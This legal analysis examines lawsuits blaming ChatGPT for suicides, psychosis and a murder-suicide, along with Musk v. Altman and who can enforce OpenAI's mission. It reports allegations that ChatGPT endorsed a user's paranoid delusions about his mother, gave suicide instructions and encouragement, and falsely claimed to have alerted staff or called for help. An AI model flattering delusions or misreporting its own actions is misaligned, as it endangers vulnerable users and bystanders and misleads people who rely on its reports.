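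Negligence is harder to establish because it requires a duty of care. Californians generally owe one another reasonable care, but they do not have to protect a stranger from somebody else's crime. The main exception is a **special relationship** with the victim or the person who poses the danger, such as a school's relationship with its pupils.

The best-known example is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told his therapist at a university clinic that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is dangerous must take reasonable steps to protect the likely victim.

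ChatGPT's imitation medical report lends some support to the comparison with a therapist. Both estates also accuse OpenAI of violating the Unfair Competition Law, and Lyons bases that claim partly on the unlicensed practice of psychology. But the legislature later narrowed therapists' liability to cases in which the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against an identifiable person. Soelberg's published chats identify Adams but contain no such threat. On that evidence even a human therapist might not be liable, so a court is unlikely to demand more of a chatbot company on this ground alone.

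OpenAI has already argued against such a duty in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company said it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. OpenAI will probably make a similar argument against Adams's estate. A broad duty would also raise the same privacy concerns as monitoring users for self-harm.

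The bank's better answer is that OpenAI helped create the danger. A person who creates a risk owes a duty of care even without a special relationship. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to reach the disc jockey forced another motorist off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court held the station liable, although the dead man had no part in the contest and the teenagers had chosen to drive recklessly.

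The bank describes ChatGPT's part in similar terms, alleging that it "put a target on the back" of Adams. It also alleges that OpenAI had stopped requiring the model to reject false premises. If a jury accepts this, OpenAI's product gave a dangerous man reasons to fear a particular person, which is more than a failure to notice that he was dangerous.

OpenAI has a strong precedent of its own in *Modisette v. Apple* (2018). A driver using Apple's FaceTime video-calling app crashed into a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. The family argued that Apple should have installed a feature it had already designed that would block the app while a user was driving. The Court of Appeal rejected the case at an early stage, holding that Apple owed the family no duty and that the iPhone's design was not a legal cause of the crash. The causation ruling is also relevant to the bank's strict liability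 claims.

Like the plaintiffs in *Modisette*, the bank says a user's act killed someone and blames a technology company for leaving out a safeguard. But ChatGPT allegedly told Soelberg that his mother was watching him and endorsed his belief that she had tried to poison him, while FaceTime did not tell the driver to ignore the road. *Weirum* seems the closer comparison if the transcripts support those allegations. If ChatGPT mostly repeated suspicions that Soelberg brought to it, *Modisette* becomes harder to distinguish.

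### Foreseeability and the crime in between

A California judge deciding whether a duty exists considers how foreseeable the harm was, how closely it was connected to the defendant's conduct, and how much a duty would burden the defendant and the public. The judge considers these factors for a general category of conduct and harm, so at this stage the bank has to show that a chatbot which confirms paranoid beliefs could foreseeably lead a user to attack someone he has come to fear. It need not show that OpenAI could have predicted what Soelberg would do.

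That claim is plausible, because persecutory delusions can lead to violence and relatives who live with the patient are obvious potential victims. In *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016), the California Supreme Court held that companies using asbestos owed a duty to people who lived with exposed workers and might breathe in fibres from their clothes. The court limited the duty to members of the household, to avoid making the companies liable to almost anyone. A similarly limited duty would cover Adams without requiring OpenAI to protect everyone its users might meet.

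OpenAI can also argue that Soelberg's crime was a **superseding cause**, meaning a later act so unexpected that it would be unfair to hold the earlier wrongdoer responsible for the harm. A deliberate killing is the kind of act that most often qualifies, but not when the risk of violence is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a hotel that leaves its doors unlocked in a dangerous area can still be liable when a criminal attacks a guest.

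OpenAI's post of 26 August 2025, three weeks after the deaths, is some evidence that it expected users to threaten others. The company wrote that human reviewers received conversations about plans to harm other people and could refer an imminent threat to the police. This helps the bank show that violence was foreseeable and that OpenAI could have intervened. But the system looked for users' plans to harm others, and may never have flagged a man who described plots against himself. Lyons alleges that ChatGPT was defective because it did not recognise patterns of paranoid psychosis or end conversations that put an identified person at risk.

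It is also unclear whom OpenAI should have warned under the failure-to-warn claim. It did not know Adams, and a warning to Soelberg might not have outweighed months of messages telling him that he was sane. A public warning about paranoid users might have helped Adams recognise the danger, but only if she knew how her son was using ChatGPT. Her estate's design claims therefore look stronger than its warning claims. The Unfair Competition Law claim is weaker still, because Adams was not a customer and had paid OpenAI nothing.

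### The federal ruling of April 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's case because of the bank's earlier suit, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*. OpenAI relied on the Colorado River doctrine, which allows a federal court, in exceptional circumstances, to defer to a state case that would resolve the same dispute.

Chief US District Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his finding of "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle the federal one. A jury could find that GPT-4o caused Adams's death by encouraging violence towards others without deciding whether it caused Soelberg's by encouraging self-harm. Seeborg added that the risks OpenAI knew about might also differ. This is awkward for the bank, because much of the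 evidence in the other suits about OpenAI's knowledge concerns suicide. Evidence that OpenAI knew GPT-4o could be too agreeable is more useful to the bank, since that fault could endanger both a user and the people around him.

Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Seeborg accused OpenAI of "repeatedly" misstating the law by treating an optional doctrine as compulsory. He was also unconvinced that a pause was needed to avoid duplicate proceedings, which he considered common. The Answer San Diego reports that he rejected OpenAI's complaints about forum shopping, or picking a favourable court, and double recovery. Some relatives may benefit from both suits, since Soelberg's son is also Adams's grandson, but compensating them for both deaths would not pay them twice for the same one.

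Seeborg decided only that the federal case could proceed alongside the state one. He did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, whether OpenAI owed Soelberg a duty, or whether the facts Lyons alleges would make the company liable. Hagens Berman lists the decision as a denied motion to dismiss, which could suggest that he ruled on those questions. As of 21 November 2026, the firm's case page showed no later ruling and named William H. Orrick as the assigned judge.

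With two cases running, OpenAI faces a risk it had hoped to avoid. If one court reaches a final judgment that GPT-4o was defective, the other estate may be able to hold OpenAI to that finding. A win would help OpenAI less in the other case, because courts do not normally bind a party to the result of a suit it took no part in.

### The mission in the two suits

Both estates sued after OpenAI's 2024 tax return became public, so their lawyers could have cited the removal of "safely", but the press accounts and Hagens Berman's summaries mention no allegation about the mission statement. Seven weeks before suing for Adams's estate, Edelson PC had accused OpenAI in the Raine case of abandoning its "safety mission".

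The reported allegations concern OpenAI's conduct instead. Lyons says the company failed to prioritise safety while pursuing a larger share of the AI market, and the bank says Altman overruled his safety team to release GPT-4o early. The mission statement still promises to benefit "all of humanity", the wording that fits Adams best because it includes people who never use ChatGPT. But that promise is too general for a court to determine from it what care OpenAI owed to a woman whose son did use ChatGPT. *Weirum* and *Kesner* give the bank more specific grounds for a duty.

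## The San Francisco coordination of twelve suits and the rulings since

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy brought together twelve suits in San Francisco, including the one by Adams's estate. The proceeding had grown to 33 suits by December, but there were still no reports of a ruling on the merits, a first trial date, a settlement or a decision on a demurrer in any of them. A demurrer is a California motion in which a defendant argues that a complaint fails in law even if every fact in it is true.

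### What coordination does

Coordination is California's procedure for putting related suits filed in different counties before one judge, who can decide shared legal questions once and organise discovery, the exchange of evidence. Unlike the members of a class action, each plaintiff keeps a separate suit with its own claims and proof of harm. The judge can still order separate trials.

The families and users behind the seven suits of November 2025 asked for their cases to be coordinated with the Raines' suit. Their petition relied on *McGhan Medical v. Superior Court* (1992), in which the Court of Appeal favoured coordinating about 600 suits over breast implants, although the implants, warnings and manufacturers differed. The eight ChatGPT suits had much more in common. They all concerned GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025, and they named almost the same defendants. The lawyers expected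 to question at least 20 OpenAI employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and wanted to avoid questioning the same people in each suit.

The Judicial Council, which oversees California's courts, assigned a judge in December to consider the request, according to Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026). Murphy heard it on 30 January and granted it. He also designated the First Appellate District to review rulings from the proceeding. If that court decides whether ChatGPT is a product, its decision will probably govern all the coordinated suits.

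### Why OpenAI wanted one judge and the Raines did not

OpenAI filed a brief supporting coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. Neither side's reasons appear in the order from the Superior Court of California, but delay may have been one of OpenAI's. The company had its own motion to pause proceedings, and Murphy cancelled the 19 February hearing on it because his order had already paused every suit. Coordination also gave OpenAI a chance to defeat a claim in all the suits with one motion, at the risk of losing in all of them if the motion failed. OpenAI showed the same preference for a single forum in March, when it asked a federal court to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's estate.

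The Raines probably had the most to lose from a delay. They had sued ten weeks before the next family, and OpenAI had already answered their complaint. Coordination made them wait for plaintiffs whose cases had barely begun and gave other lawyers a say in running the litigation. The bank, which has the same lawyers as the Raines, could also argue that its suit was different because it was suing Microsoft as well as OpenAI, over the killing of a woman who had never used ChatGPT.

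The bank's objection was weaker, because *McGhan* lets the coordinating judge separate a case with unusual issues. The Raines were right to be concerned about time, since six months after Murphy's order the new judge was still deciding which lawyers would lead the plaintiffs' side.

### The suits were on hold when the mission change became news

Murphy had paused all twelve suits until a trial judge took over the proceeding. OpenAI was still waiting for that appointment on 27 February, so the suits were on hold when Willison, Ebrahim and Gioino published their articles between 13 and 23 February. During those weeks, no plaintiff in the proceeding could ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over documents about the new wording, and OpenAI could not file a new challenge to any complaint.

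*California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (Mealey's, 2026) reported on 12 March that the Judicial Council had approved the coordination. Judge Ethan P. Schulman of San Francisco Superior Court now runs the proceeding. His appointment ended the pause, but its exact date is unclear.

### The twelve suits

| Suit | County where filed | Person harmed | Age | Death or injury alleged |
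|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | San Francisco | Adam Raine | 16 | Suicide |
| Lacey | San Francisco | Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Suicide |
| Enneking | San Francisco | Joshua Enneking | 26 | Suicide |
| Irwin | San Francisco | Jacob Irwin | 30 | Mania and psychosis |
| First County Bank | San Francisco | Suzanne Adams | 83 | Her son killed her |
| Shamblin | Los Angeles | Zane Shamblin | 23 | Suicide |
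| Fox | Los Angeles | Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Delusions, then suicide |
| Gray | Los Angeles | Austin Gordon | 40 | Suicide |
| Brooks | Los Angeles | Allan Brooks | 48 | Delusions; damage to career and finances |
| Madden | Los Angeles | Hannah Madden | 32 | Delusions, involuntary commitment, debt |
| DeCruise | San Diego | Darian DeCruise | Unknown; a college student | Psychosis |
| Jacquez | Alameda | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

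Seven of the suits concern a death and four concern a surviving user. The twelfth suit, Jacquez, could belong to either group, because its facts do not appear in Murphy's order or in the main press accounts of the proceeding. The order gives only the county, the case number and the date the court received notice of the suit, 29 January, the day before the hearing.

The lawyers who had asked for coordination also listed a thirteenth suit, by Taylor Rose Knowlton, in a spreadsheet that they emailed to the court before the hearing. Murphy left it out only because he had no evidence that anyone had given the formal notice that court rules require. He allowed the lawyers to raise it with the trial judge.

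Knowlton's suit probably explains why some reports counted thirteen suits. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gave that number on 2 February, after the hearing but before Murphy issued his written order. The Answer San Diego still used it in April, describing the bank's suit as joined with a dozen others. The written order covers twelve, the figure in MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). However, MLex wrongly called them all wrongful-death suits, since Brooks, Irwin, Madden and DeCruise are alive.

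The count of ten comes from Mealey's, which described the Judicial Council as coordinating an "initial batch". It is unclear which two of the twelve suits were initially left out. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes the Council's order as covering suits from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego. If that description is exact, the first batch included Jacquez, the only one of the twelve from Alameda, and DeCruise, the only one from San Diego.

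### From twelve suits to 33

At a hearing on 24 July, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, wrote that the litigation could last for years. On 4 August Schulman approved a leadership team that the plaintiffs' lawyers had jointly proposed, with four co-lead counsel, one liaison counsel and a six-member steering committee. He warned that he would restructure the team if its members did not cooperate, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

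One of the four is Rachel Lanier, whose firm represents the Shamblins. Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* put the number of coordinated suits at 19, fewer than the two dozen in July, perhaps because some plaintiffs had sued but not yet formally joined the proceeding.

More suits have followed. Paul Hebert, who founded a group for people recovering from dependence on AI, sued in May over psychological harm and alleged that OpenAI had ignored four notifications about suicide in 2025, Tech Observer reported. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more San Francisco suits on 16 October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. On 1 December, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the total at 33, almost three times the number in Murphy's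 order but well short of 50.

The total leaves out suits in other courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight of these, which state attorneys general announced on 14 October. The total also leaves out an earlier suit by Florida's attorney general, which Rinkerman (2026) calls the first by a state against OpenAI.

The latest account of the proceeding, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Several defences could end some claims before a jury hears any evidence. If the claims survive, the plaintiffs can press for OpenAI's internal safety evaluations, red-teaming records and discussions about when to release GPT-4o. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that discovery will be the "real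 battleground". That seems right, because internal records could confirm or refute the Raines' account of a rushed launch.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important ruling on these defences so far comes from a suit against another company. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, in a Florida federal court that October. The Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center represented her and later brought the November suits against OpenAI.

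Character Technologies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss Garcia's suit. In its motion, excerpted in slides from George Mason University (2026), the company compared the suit to failed ones over music, films and video games, arguing that Garcia was also blaming speech for an injury. It also argued that product liability law does not apply to a service or to "intangible content and ideas", and that it had no legal duty towards her son.

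On 21 May 2025 Conway let most of the case continue. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product insofar as Garcia's claims concerned its design. In July she refused the company permission to appeal immediately.

ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* (2025) reported that Conway also kept Google in the case because of its alleged role in developing the technology. That ruling could help First County Bank's claim against Microsoft. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) notes that liability can extend beyond the company whose name is on a product to others that allegedly supplied a component or enabled the harm. But the bank mainly alleges that Microsoft approved the release of GPT-4o, which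 is different from helping to build it.

In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. As a result, no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death of Garcia's son, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Conway's ruling is a preliminary one by a federal trial judge under Florida law. Schulman may find it persuasive, but he does not have to follow it.

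### Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service

OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings in the coordinated proceeding, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If Schulman agrees, the plaintiffs will lose their strict liability claims. They will then have to prove that OpenAI was careless, and OpenAI will no longer have to prove that the benefits of its design outweighed the risks.

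A similar California proceeding suggests that this question need not decide the whole case, though the second National Law Review article calls it "dispositive". In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed the strict liability claims against Meta and other social media companies but let negligence claims continue. One of the suits in that proceeding, *KGM v. Meta*, has since ended in a $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube. Rachel Lanier, a lawyer for the ChatGPT plaintiffs, co-led the trial team that won that verdict without strict liability.

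Negligence claims are also at some risk. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), another California trial judge dismissed a negligent design claim because Facebook seemed more like a service than a product. Most of the ChatGPT plaintiffs also claim negligent design. They can reduce the risk by also pleading that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care in running ChatGPT, since service providers owe that duty too.

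The plaintiffs' best answer is to argue about ChatGPT's individual features rather than ChatGPT as a whole. In 2023 a federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, examined social media platforms feature by feature and treated parental controls and age checks, among other things, as products. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) explains that courts using this approach ask whether a feature works like something product liability law already covers, such as a safety mechanism. The Raines' demands for age verification and an automatic end to dangerous conversations fit this approach well.

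Sycophancy is harder to treat as a product defect than a missing age check, which can be described without reading any conversations, because a model's tendency to flatter appears only in the words it produces. OpenAI can cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people became seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that strict liability covered the book as a physical object but not the ideas in it. The court distinguished navigation charts, which other courts had treated as products because people use them as tools, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also qualify as a product.

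ChatGPT resembles both the mushroom book and the charts. Brooks was using it as a tool to check an answer when he asked whether his mathematics was real, and it allegedly failed more than 50 times. Gray's claim about the reinterpretation of *Goodnight Moon* looks more like a complaint about ideas. The plaintiffs can respond that OpenAI's training produced the same excessive agreement in many unrelated conversations, which suggests that the fault lies in the model rather than in any particular idea.

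### Whether anyone can identify the defect

A related difficulty is that nobody programs a chatbot's replies line by line. The first National Law Review article quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, as writing in April 2025 that developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level," why a generative AI system makes particular choices. A defendant could argue that a plaintiff who cannot explain why a chatbot gave a reply cannot propose a safer design.

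This objection is weaker than it first appears, because neither of California's two tests for a design defect requires an explanation of every internal step. The plaintiffs need to show that a different design decision would have changed the model's behaviour. OpenAI has already supplied one example by withdrawing the April 2025 update to GPT-4o to make the model less sycophantic, which did not require tracing the cause of each flattering reply.

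Causation may still be harder to prove because the technology is opaque. OpenAI could argue that even a better-trained model would sometimes have given a dangerous answer. Experts could test this by running the plaintiffs' conversations many times through different versions of the model, if OpenAI has kept those versions and hands them over.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a Facebook user posts a libel, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook. Social media companies have defeated many suits by invoking Section 230.

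ChatGPT's replies are different because OpenAI's own model writes them. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal shortly after the Raines sued that Section 230 gives OpenAI no protection here because the company itself publishes what ChatGPT writes. The second National Law Review article also calls the defence highly unlikely to succeed.

OpenAI's best argument is that a language model learns from text that other people wrote and responds to what the user types. OpenAI might compare ChatGPT to a search engine that summarises outside material. But Section 230 also counts anyone who helps to create or develop information as its provider. ChatGPT generated new text, rather than retrieving an existing document, when it told Zane Shamblin that he "did good" and when it assessed Soelberg's delusions. During the argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), US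 Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text might fall outside Section 230 for this reason, but the Court did not decide the point.

*Garcia* offers little guidance on Section 230, because Character Technologies did not rely on it in its motion. The defence could still matter in the coordinated suits, since OpenAI would have a better claim to protection for any reply in which ChatGPT merely repeated a passage from a website. But most of the messages the plaintiffs quote are personal responses to an individual user, which no website could have supplied.

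### Free speech

The petitioners expected OpenAI's demurrers to include First Amendment arguments. OpenAI has evidently used this defence elsewhere. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that, in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow told a federal court that the company cannot hide behind the First Amendment.

If OpenAI claims ChatGPT's replies as its own speech, it undermines any argument under Section 230 that somebody else provided them. Character Technologies avoided that problem by relying on its users' right to receive information, whoever or whatever produces it. OpenAI can make the same argument, which is a serious one because people use ChatGPT to discuss politics, religion and medicine, and a company that feared liability for every upsetting answer might make it refuse to discuss those subjects at all.

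Even so, a finding that ChatGPT's output is speech would not automatically protect OpenAI. In *Weirum v. RKO General*, the case about the race to reach a disc jockey, the radio station raised the First Amendment. The California Supreme Court dismissed the argument in a few lines, holding that the Constitution does not excuse a physical injury merely because words caused it. *McCollum v. CBS*, in which the Court of Appeal protected Ozzy Osbourne's songs, favours OpenAI, but Osbourne recorded them for the general public rather than for one listener.

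Two criminal cases from other states involve messages to particular people and are closer to what the plaintiffs describe. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), a man had sought out suicidal people online and encouraged them to end their lives. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the state could punish him for assisting a suicide, including by giving instructions, but not for merely encouraging or advising one. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to go through with his suicide. It rejected her free-speech defence because she had used words to overcome the will of a vulnerable person.

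Neither case binds a California court, but they suggest that the defence will affect some suits more than others. The Raines, Lacey and Enneking allege that ChatGPT gave instructions, which even the Minnesota court did not protect. Gray relies more on encouragement, so OpenAI could use the Minnesota ruling against her and against any plaintiff who relies on the encouragement provision of California's assisted-suicide law. The Shamblins' account of ChatGPT's messages in their son's last hours is closer to the Massachusetts case. The comparison is imperfect because the defendants in both cases were people who knew what they were doing, while no OpenAI employee wrote those messages.

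The First Amendment could also limit the changes a court can order OpenAI to make. Age checks and alerts to parents don't depend on ChatGPT's opinions, so a court could probably require them without much difficulty. An order to make ChatGPT less agreeable would be harder to defend, because a judge would have to decide how much agreement is too much. A narrower order might forbid ChatGPT to claim that it has run tests, alerted staff or called for help when it has not. Such false statements have much weaker protection, and Brooks, Enneking and the Shamblins all allege that ChatGPT made them.

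## Musk v. Altman and who can enforce OpenAI's mission

The families and users suing over ChatGPT use OpenAI's mission as background. Elon Musk, who founded the company with Sam Altman and others in 2015, made the mission central to his own suit, *Musk v. Altman*. He accused OpenAI of betraying the charitable purpose he had funded. A federal jury in Oakland, California, heard three weeks of testimony in April and May 2026 and found that he had sued too late, so there is still no ruling on whether OpenAI betrayed its mission.

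### Musk's claims and the promises behind them

Musk gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars in its early years and left its board in 2018. He sued in federal court on 5 August 2024 and added Microsoft as a defendant that November.

Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. People who accept money for a charitable purpose must use it for that purpose, and Musk said Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had used OpenAI's assets to build a business instead. He also claimed they had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped them. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

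Musk relied mainly on statements from 2015. OpenAI's original certificate of incorporation, the founding document a Delaware company files with the state, included a promise that its technology would "benefit the public". It also described the corporation as "not organized for the private gain of any person". In December 2015 the founders announced that their research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI later removed that phrase from its tax return, along with "safely". Musk also cited an email in which Altman called safety "a first-class requirement".

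The promises about profit mattered most to Musk's case. The word "safely" could hardly have helped him, because OpenAI first used it in its tax return for 2022, after he had stopped giving money.

At a January 2026 hearing, the judge said a jury would have to decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would not become a for-profit company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jurors that there was no evidence of such a promise, or of any restriction on Musk's gifts. She added that Musk had joined discussions about a for-profit subsidiary before he left the board, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports. Altman denied that he had tried to "steal a charity" and testified that OpenAI could not have raised the money it needed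 without a for-profit structure, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

### What the jury heard about safety

The judge was Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had also made the 2023 ruling on social media features. Before testimony began, she told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to the Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*. Her warning limited discussion of those risks but did not exclude it.

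Musk's expert on AI safety was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He offered four opinions, and OpenAI asked Gonzalez Rogers to exclude all of them. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she allowed three: that AI is a powerful technology, that it carries substantial risks without more research into controlling it, and that companies have strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) despite those risks. She excluded the fourth, that the risks could become catastrophic. Russell had cited other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction without adopting them, and she thought such numbers could unfairly prejudice the jury.

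OpenAI had objected that Russell said nothing about its safety practices. Gonzalez Rogers answered that his testimony could still help jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. Jurors heard about the dangers of AI in general because those dangers helped explain why a nonprofit might matter. Unlike the ChatGPT suits, the trial did not require them to decide whether any OpenAI product was safe.

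The limits were hard to maintain. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that on 30 April Gonzalez Rogers again barred Russell from discussing extinction. But jurors had already heard Musk say that superhuman AI might kill everyone, and Russell later told them that the "winner take all" contest over AI was itself a threat to humanity, according to SecurityWeek.

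Two of her other rulings could matter to the ChatGPT plaintiffs. In one, she excluded as hearsay social media posts from 17 May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive explained why he had left. She did not name him, but the date and description fit Jan Leike, whose public complaint about safety is part of the Raines' case. Her ruling does not bind a state judge, but the Raines would be safer calling Leike as a witness than relying on his posts.

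She also let OpenAI's witnesses say that the company had negotiated its restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but barred them from saying that neither had objected to the result. Nobody from either office was due to testify, so Musk's lawyers could not have questioned them about it. OpenAI may face the same obstacle if it cites the attorneys general's decisions to a state jury as evidence that it behaved responsibly.

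### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours over whether Musk had sued too late. That depended on whether his claims had arisen before certain dates, which The American Bazaar gives as 5 August 2021 for the charitable trust claim, 5 August 2022 for unjust enrichment and 14 November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft. Musk said he had concluded only in 2023 that OpenAI was becoming a for-profit venture. Local News Matters reports that the jurors unanimously found both main claims too late, and that the claim against Microsoft failed with the charitable trust claim.

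The finding was advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it immediately and dismissed the claims as untimely.

The verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors answered questions only about timing. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts came with conditions, whether OpenAI's turn to profit broke a charitable trust, or whether its mission required it to put safety first. Afterwards, both sides read more into the verdict. William Savitt, another of OpenAI's lawyers, said the jury had found that Musk's accounts were "stories, not facts", the Daily Journal reports. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity and that the only question was when.

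Musk announced that he would appeal to the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that the appeal would be hard to win, Fortune (2026) reported. An appeals court normally defers to findings of fact, and she had left the question of timing to a jury because the two sides disagreed about the facts. By early December there were no reports of a decision.

The verdict does not stop others from trying to enforce OpenAI's mission. California's attorney general, for example, has ten years to sue over a charitable trust, far longer than Musk had.

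### Attorneys general, donors and directors

A charity's mission usually benefits the public. If anyone could sue to enforce it, a charity might spend its money on lawyers, so state law gives the task mainly to the attorney general.

California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, protecting their assets and making sure that charities follow their articles of incorporation. This responsibility extends to nonprofits from other states that do business in California, including the OpenAI Foundation, which is incorporated in Delaware. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

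An injured ChatGPT user is one of the people OpenAI's mission is meant to benefit, but so is everyone else, and the user has no more right than they do to enforce it. California's courts make an exception for people with a special and definite interest in a charity, such as members of a small group it was set up to serve. A user hurt by a product that the charity's subsidiary sells can sue over the injury, but the injury does not give them the kind of interest they would need to challenge how the charity uses its assets.

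Donors can sue in narrow cases. In *L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), the California Court of Appeal let a donor sue over the claim that the university had ignored the written conditions on a $1 million gift for a professorship. Eddy argued against this kind of claim by saying that Musk had attached no conditions to his gifts. A ChatGPT subscriber has an even weaker argument than Musk, because subscribers pay the business for a service rather than giving to the charity.

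A charity's own directors can also go to court. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court let a minority of a charity's trustees sue the majority for diverting its assets. A dissenting director of the OpenAI Foundation might bring a similar suit, although a court could decide that Delaware law applies. Musk was no longer a director when he sued, having left the board six years earlier.

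California's attorney general can also authorise a private person to sue on the state's behalf. But in April 2025 the office declined to join Musk's suit, and an injured user has no right to demand authorisation.

### Shareholders and the public benefit corporation

Different rules apply to OpenAI Group PBC, the business that sells ChatGPT. Under section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation.

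People harmed by ChatGPT clearly fall into the second group. But under the same section, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Directors must therefore weigh the interests of ChatGPT's users, but the users cannot sue them for weighing those interests badly.

Under Section 367, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can bring that kind of suit. OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion in October 2025, so 2% was worth roughly $10 billion. If OpenAI lists its shares on a stock exchange, the threshold falls to 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Many more investors could then sue, but most would have bought their shares to make money and would have little reason to sue for more caution.

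Even a shareholder who qualifies to sue would find the case hard to win. Delaware law protects directors' decisions about how to balance competing interests if the directors were informed, had no personal stake, and did not choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve.

The Foundation has a simpler remedy: it appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can remove them. But Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who had opposed the original plan, points out that shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote. They can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months, but a director who put the mission ahead of profits too often might still be at risk.

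### The safety terms of October 2025

The default rules would have let OpenAI Group's directors weigh safety against profit, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware changed that as a condition of not opposing the restructuring. California's Rob Bonta set out his terms in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) dated 27 October, and Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection with very similar terms the next day.

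OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation now requires its directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues". They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The 2% stake requirement in section 367 applies to shareholder suits about the balancing duty. A shareholder suing over the safety rule might not need that stake, because the rule replaces balancing, but no court appears to have considered the point.

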